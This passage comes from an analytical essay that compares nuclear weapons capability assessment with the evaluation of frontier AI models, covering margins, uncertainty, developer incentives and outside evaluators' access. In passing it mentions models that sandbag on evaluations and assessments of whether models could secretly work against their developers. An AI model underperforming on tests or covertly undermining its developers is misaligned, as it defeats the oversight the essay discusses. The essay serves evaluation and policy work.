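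North Korea has since flown larger missiles. In October 2024 it tested the Hwasong-19, which it said reached a height of more than 7,600 kilometres. When asked whether North Korea could bring a warhead safely back through the atmosphere, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the region, replied, "We've not yet seen that capability".

US officials made stronger claims in 2026. In March, the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment confirmed that North Korea had successfully tested ICBMs that can reach the whole American mainland, according to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026). Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that North Korea could already strike the American homeland, according to the Taiwanese news site ETtoday (2026). In April, a defence official was more cautious, testifying that North Korea's nuclear forces were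 "increasingly capable" of doing so, as cited in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Report to Congress on North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026).

Some independent experts still see re-entry as an unsolved problem, while others find that hard to believe after so many years of work, according to CBS News' *North Korea tests missile that it claims can target U.S. mainland*. In October, experts cited in The Korea Times' *North Korea's diversifying missile arsenal complicates South's defense* (2026) judged that North Korea had not demonstrated a reliable ability to strike the U.S. mainland. The newspaper's list of 16 ballistic missile launches in 2026 includes no ICBM.

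These statements conflict less than they seem to. A missile can have the range to reach a city, and might well destroy it, even though nobody has shown that it would do so reliably. Gabbard's statement is the hardest to reconcile with Paparo's, and no publicly known flight test explains the change. She may have had secret evidence, or she may have been willing to credit a capability without the demonstration that Paparo was asked about.

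### How much proof each decision needs

An intelligence analyst's job is to estimate how likely the missile is to work and to say which parts of the estimate rest on tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the re-entry vehicle's design is sound, and that if it is, there is a 56% chance that everything else on a given missile works. One missile then has about a 34% chance of destroying its target. The analyst would be wrong to report either that North Korea has the capability or that it doesn't.

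A defence planner can act on much less than certainty, since even a 34% chance of losing a city justifies expensive precautions. Narang made this point by asking whether anyone would be willing to bet New York. If North Korea fires three such missiles, the chance that at least one works rises to about 55%, provided that failures unrelated to the re-entry design are independent. The chance can't rise above 60% however many it fires, because a bad re-entry design would make them all fail.

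Test measurements that are enough to make a rival cautious can be far too little for a planner who has to rely on the weapon. A Chinese or Pakistani general might sensibly assume that India's hydrogen bomb works, but an Indian general who makes the same assumption could be counting on a weapon that fails. Santhanam complained that India had deployed its fission bomb but, 11 years after the test, had still not turned the thermonuclear device into a usable weapon.

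A negotiator who accuses another country of breaking an agreement usually needs evidence that third parties will accept. The United States damaged its own case for the test ban in 1997 by wrongly accusing Russia of a secret nuclear test on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) lists that accusation among the events that raised doubts about whether the United States could monitor the treaty.

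The Indian dispute mattered to the same treaty because, if India's stated yields were right, its rocks produced weaker signals than outsiders assumed, and a small secret test there would be harder to detect. Sikka and colleagues calculated that the network might then miss explosions of 0.1 to 1 kiloton at Pokhran. Douglas and colleagues replied that even on India's figures the network should be good enough to deter cheating. Negotiators could accept that answer without deciding who was right about the hydrogen bomb.

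Other diplomatic decisions need even less detail. In 1998 a State Department official told the Los Angeles Times that the department would not argue with the seismologists about the number of explosions, because what mattered was that India and Pakistan had both tested. When North Korea announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests in April 2018, other governments could welcome it without knowing whether its re-entry vehicle worked. They would have needed to know that to judge how much the halt would achieve, since a ban on test flights limits a country much more if it still has a problem to solve.

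## What nuclear practice offers AI evaluation, and where the comparison fails

AI evaluators might copy four practices from the analysts in the nuclear cases. These analysts judged components separately, checked partial tests against past explosions, stated margins together with uncertainties, and used outsiders' measurements.

Published work on nuclear lessons for AI is mostly about verifying arms-control agreements. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews how countries check that others keep their promises. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want AI researchers to help develop such checks for military AI. A treaty inspector has to find out whether a country has something it promised not to have, not whether it would work. In South Africa, inspectors accounted for the uranium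 without having to establish that the bombs would have exploded. This work is therefore more useful for questions of measurement and access than for judging harm from a test score.

### Judging parts without a theory of the whole

Acton could judge North Korea's missile part by part because physics determines what a missile needs and how its parts affect one another. A heavier warhead shortens the range by an amount engineers can calculate. If the re-entry vehicle burns up, the missile can't destroy a city, however good its engines are.

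AI evaluators can also list the parts of a task, as AISI did for self-replication, and the list shows which obstacles remain. But they have no equation for combining the results. In *RangeFactory*, for example, flaws that an agent could exploit individually often didn't combine into a complete attack. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is "very difficult" to make sure we can infer much from test results about untested settings.

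The list of required skills may also be wrong, since an accomplice or an unexpected route can make the tested skill unnecessary. Failure on one skill is therefore weaker evidence against a claim of dangerous AI capability than a failed heat shield is against a claim that a missile works.

Fujimoto and Benz attribute part of the difference to measurement. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Trained experts can check such a measurement against an objective standard, but Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

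This is too pessimistic about some parts of hacking, where a computer can check whether an exploit has worked. But evaluators lack a reliable way to estimate, from a working exploit, the chance of a successful attack on a well-defended company.

### Calibrating with too few full tests

Indian scientists could calibrate the Pokhran test site from a single earlier explosion because they took the slope of their formula from sites where other countries had exploded many devices. Evaluators in biology have no similar source for a slope, and they have little more than one uncertain data point, from the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models. They therefore can't say whether a ten-point rise in a model's score on a virology test should make a novice who uses it much more successful in the laboratory or hardly more successful.

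Evaluators of hacking are better off because they can run the same model on short puzzles and on whole simulated attacks, as often as their budget allows, and measure how well the puzzle results predict the attack results. But a relationship fitted on undefended networks may fail on defended ones, much as the Nevada formula failed in Kazakhstan. Data from real attacks could help correct it, but nobody knows how many attempts have failed.

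AI evaluators have one advantage over nuclear testers in that they can run an old model again on a new test, whereas a nuclear test destroys the warhead. If a model that gave novices little help in a trial also passes the new test, then passing that test is poor evidence of danger. This check is possible only if the old model remains available. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, consider continued access to superseded models important for repeating results.

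### Margins that don't last

Nuclear laboratories use the ratio of margin to uncertainty, M/U, and we can calculate it for Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4. The company had set 2.8 as the limit of acceptable uplift and measured 2.53, so the margin was 0.27. The rough 95% interval reached 3.7, about 1.2 above the measured value, which makes the ratio about 0.2. It would have to be well above 1 to give confidence that the model was below the limit.

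Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so raising the ratio to 1 would take roughly 19 times as many people, or between 150 and 190 per group. A larger sample wouldn't reduce the uncertainty from poor elicitation, from sandbagging, or from using a written plan to predict what someone could do in practice.

A weapon's minimum requirement is also a physical fact, even if experts are unsure of its exact value. Anthropic chose the 2.8 limit, and another company could choose a different one. Stating M and U would still help readers see whether a company was relying on a wide margin or a lucky score.

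An evaluator's stated uncertainty can include more than statistical error. According to Infobae, Anthropic's benchmark index showed a 1.9-fold acceleration in its models' progress, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's range was wider, from 1.3 to 3, and METR also had doubts about the index itself.

AI margins also go out of date quickly. American nuclear laboratories worry about small repairs that accumulate over decades, but an AI model can change as soon as someone gives it a new tool or a larger token budget. Its name may stay the same, as it did for the two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three successive internal models between July and October 2026. If the relevant ability doubles every six months, as Anthropic found for hacking in 2025, new models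 will use up a fourfold margin in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so U may grow while M shrinks.

AI companies that clear a model because it is no more capable than its predecessor are relying on similarity, as American laboratories would be if they certified a new warhead because it closely resembled tested ones. But warhead designers can compare materials and dimensions, while AI companies mostly compare test scores, and the tests may miss the same ability in both models.

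### What can be counted

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, so an inspector who has accounted for all the material can put an upper limit on the number of weapons. The closest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip. Baker concludes that, with substantial preparation, checking compliance with rules on training that uses thousands of these chips would be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed.

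Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, emphasise instead that AI is digital and that advances happen in small laboratories and computing clusters. The two views fit different stages. Training a leading model takes equipment that inspectors could count, but anyone with the weights can copy the finished model. Pan and colleagues ran two copies of theirs on eight processors. Even a perfect count of chips would give only an upper limit on computation, and two companies with the same number of chips could have models of very different ability.

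### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

States have reasons both to exaggerate their weapons capabilities and to hide them. North Korea gains from convincing Washington that its missile works, while South Africa kept its weapons secret for years. Bayes' rule shows why a state's claims about its weapons are often uninformative. Suppose a government would announce a working hydrogen bomb 95% of the time if it had one, and 80% of the time if the test had partly failed. If the probability that the bomb works was 10% before the announcement, it would rise only to about 12% afterward.

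AI developers can be tempted both to exaggerate a model's ability to attract customers and to understate its danger to avoid delay. They face both temptations at once because customers, investors and regulators all read the same announcement. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research warned in 2024 that without hard constraints, companies in a race could easily slip into "motivated reasoning" and cut safety work short. The same finding can also be both a safety warning and good news for the company, as when METR reported that models from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, were improving about twice as fast as before.

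Actions that cost the company money are more informative. Suppose a developer would delay a profitable release 60% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it weren't. A delay would then raise a 10% probability of danger to about 57%. (These percentages are invented, and real delays can have other causes.)

A reassuring conclusion from a developer deserves the opposite treatment, since the company benefits if people believe it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the size and framing of the staff survey and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November,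 agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Neither review shows that Anthropic was dishonest, but both show why readers should judge the evidence separately from the company's conclusion.

Developers also withhold evidence, sometimes for good reasons. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the evidence the company removed from METR's report on Anthropic's pace of development was commercially sensitive and useful to other developers. He accepts that removing it makes METR's work harder to check.

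An honest company and a dishonest one could both give those reasons, so a redaction by itself is little evidence either way. Readers therefore have to rely on whoever saw the material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) at least lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also says that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, which makes it more important for somebody else to see it.

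### Measuring without permission

Foreign seismologists disputed India's claimed yields without India's cooperation. Baker describes an international network of 300 stations that detect waves and airborne particles from nuclear tests. A state can't stop the waves from reaching other countries, even if it refuses to publish its own measurements.

Downloadable AI models allow something similar. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023. Three were done without the developer's involvement, all on models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights are public. This kind of independent evaluation comes late, after the model has been released. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had published no safety tests with its V3.2 model, and pointed out that a company can't take back a model once people have downloaded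 it.

Outsiders can test the public version of a model that stays on the company's servers after it is released. Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards may hide what the model can do, and that usage limits may prevent evaluators from running enough trials. If the company uses a model only internally, outsiders have nothing to measure unless the model does something outside the company. Hugging Face's records of the July attack are the closest AI equivalent to a seismic reading, but they exist only because Hugging Face was a victim.

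Otherwise, evaluators are more like nuclear inspectors, who need permission to enter. Baker's history shows that what inspectors find depends heavily on where they may look. The older inspection system concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments greatly strengthened the system in response.

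Baker finds that the strongest systems have had no known major failures. But there have been at most a few known attempts to cheat on them, and the count would not include undetected violations.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. In January 2026 they proposed three levels of access.

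| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to the model's internals, with the ability to train it further | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

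The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to the code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative processes", but this is their interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

The differences affect what a failed test can prove. Taylor and colleagues recovered a sandbagging model's hidden ability by training it on one correct answer. An evaluator with only black-box access can't train the model this way, so a low score leaves more doubt about whether the model lacks the ability.

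The time evaluators have with a model also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

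An evaluator with deeper access could leak trade secrets or misuse a version of the model without safeguards, and the company's staff have to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, restricted accounts and software that lets evaluators run tests without handling the weights. The neutron measurements similarly let inspectors identify a missile without taking its warhead apart.

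### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The White House accord that both companies signed later that month also includes outside assessment, but it is voluntary.

Anthropic has so far gone further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes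 about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But unlike Anthropic, a bank can't choose its regulator or dismiss the examiners. Anthropic also says that evaluators should be financially independent of the company they assess. METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepts free use of companies' models. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Accenture may be too large to depend on that money, but a group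 of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI must confirm information from staff conversations before Apollo publishes it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
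| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet final |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

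These terms fall well short of what an employee can see. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment teams. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

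Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as a first step but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Baker's history offers some support for starting small, since each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one. It also shows the danger of stopping there, because inspectors confined to declared sites missed the undeclared ones. Similarly, an assessor confined to one training run can't report what happened in another.

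OpenAI's four agreements also mostly concern what models are inclined to do and whether the company would notice. They may help indirectly with capability claims, for instance if training records show that a model has learned to underperform on tests. Of the arrangements announced so far, SecureBio's review of the chemical and biological chapter in Anthropic's August risk report comes closest to addressing a claim about weapons. SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish, though Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom after the review.
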